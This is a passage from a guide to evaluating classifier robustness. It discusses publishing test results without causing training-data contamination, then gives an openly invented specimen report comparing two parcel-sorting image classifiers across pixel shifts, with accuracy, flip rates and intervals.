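The main objection to full release is contamination, where test questions end up in the training data of later models. Evaluators can reduce this risk by publishing an identifier and a score for each version without the question. Readers can then compute strict accuracy, percentiles and paired intervals, but not a flip rate, which also counts changes from one wrong answer to another. Publishing the chosen options would allow that calculation, but the options and scores together would reveal the right answers.

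### A specimen report

The following report describes an invented classifier, ParcelNet 2, and compares it with its equally invented predecessor, ParcelNet 1.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Sort photographs of parcels into 12 types |
| Intended use | A fixed camera above a conveyor belt, where vibration moves the picture by up to 8 pixels |
| Inputs | 1,000 photographs from this camera, each of a different parcel, none used in training |
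| Transformations | 16 shifts of up to 8 pixels, made by moving the crop window. Eight are even in both directions and eight are odd in at least one |
| Right answer | Unchanged. Two people labeled 200 shifted pictures without seeing the originals and got every type right |
| Main score | Average accuracy over the 16 shifts with equal weights, fixed before testing |
| Repeated runs | 100 pictures run twice gave identical outputs, so each version needed one run |
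| Number of runs | 17 versions × 1,000 photographs = 17,000 per model |
| Intervals | 95%, from 10,000 resamples of whole photographs, with all versions and both models' answers kept together |
| Not tested | Rotation, changes in lighting, damaged parcels |
| Published data | 34,000 rows with photograph number, shift, model, predicted type, probability and score |

| Measure | ParcelNet 2 | ParcelNet 1 | Difference in points (interval) |
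|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unshifted | 86.0% | 85.0% | +1.0 (−1.1 to +3.1) |
| **Average accuracy over 16 shifts** | 85.2% | 84.6% | +0.6 (−1.4 to +2.6) |
| Right on at least 15 of 16 shifts | 77.8% | 81.0% | −3.2 (−5.6 to −0.8) |
| Strict accuracy, all 17 versions | 71.0% | 78.0% | −7.0 (−9.5 to −4.5) |
| Flip rate | 5.0% | 2.8% | +2.2 (+1.2 to +3.2) |
| Flip rate, even shifts | 2.6% | 2.7% | −0.1 (−0.8 to +0.6) |
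| Flip rate, other shifts | 7.4% | 2.9% | +4.5 (+3.1 to +5.9) |
| Vulnerability | 21.0% | 10.0% | +11.0 (+8.2 to +13.8) |

The main score does not distinguish the two models. ParcelNet 2 changes its answer on about twice as many photographs as ParcelNet 1, and almost all of the extra changes occur at odd shifts, so its developers should check how it subsamples images. A warehouse that photographs each parcel once has no clear reason to prefer either model, but one that photographs parcels at two points on the belt and stops the belt when the answers differ should keep ParcelNet 1.
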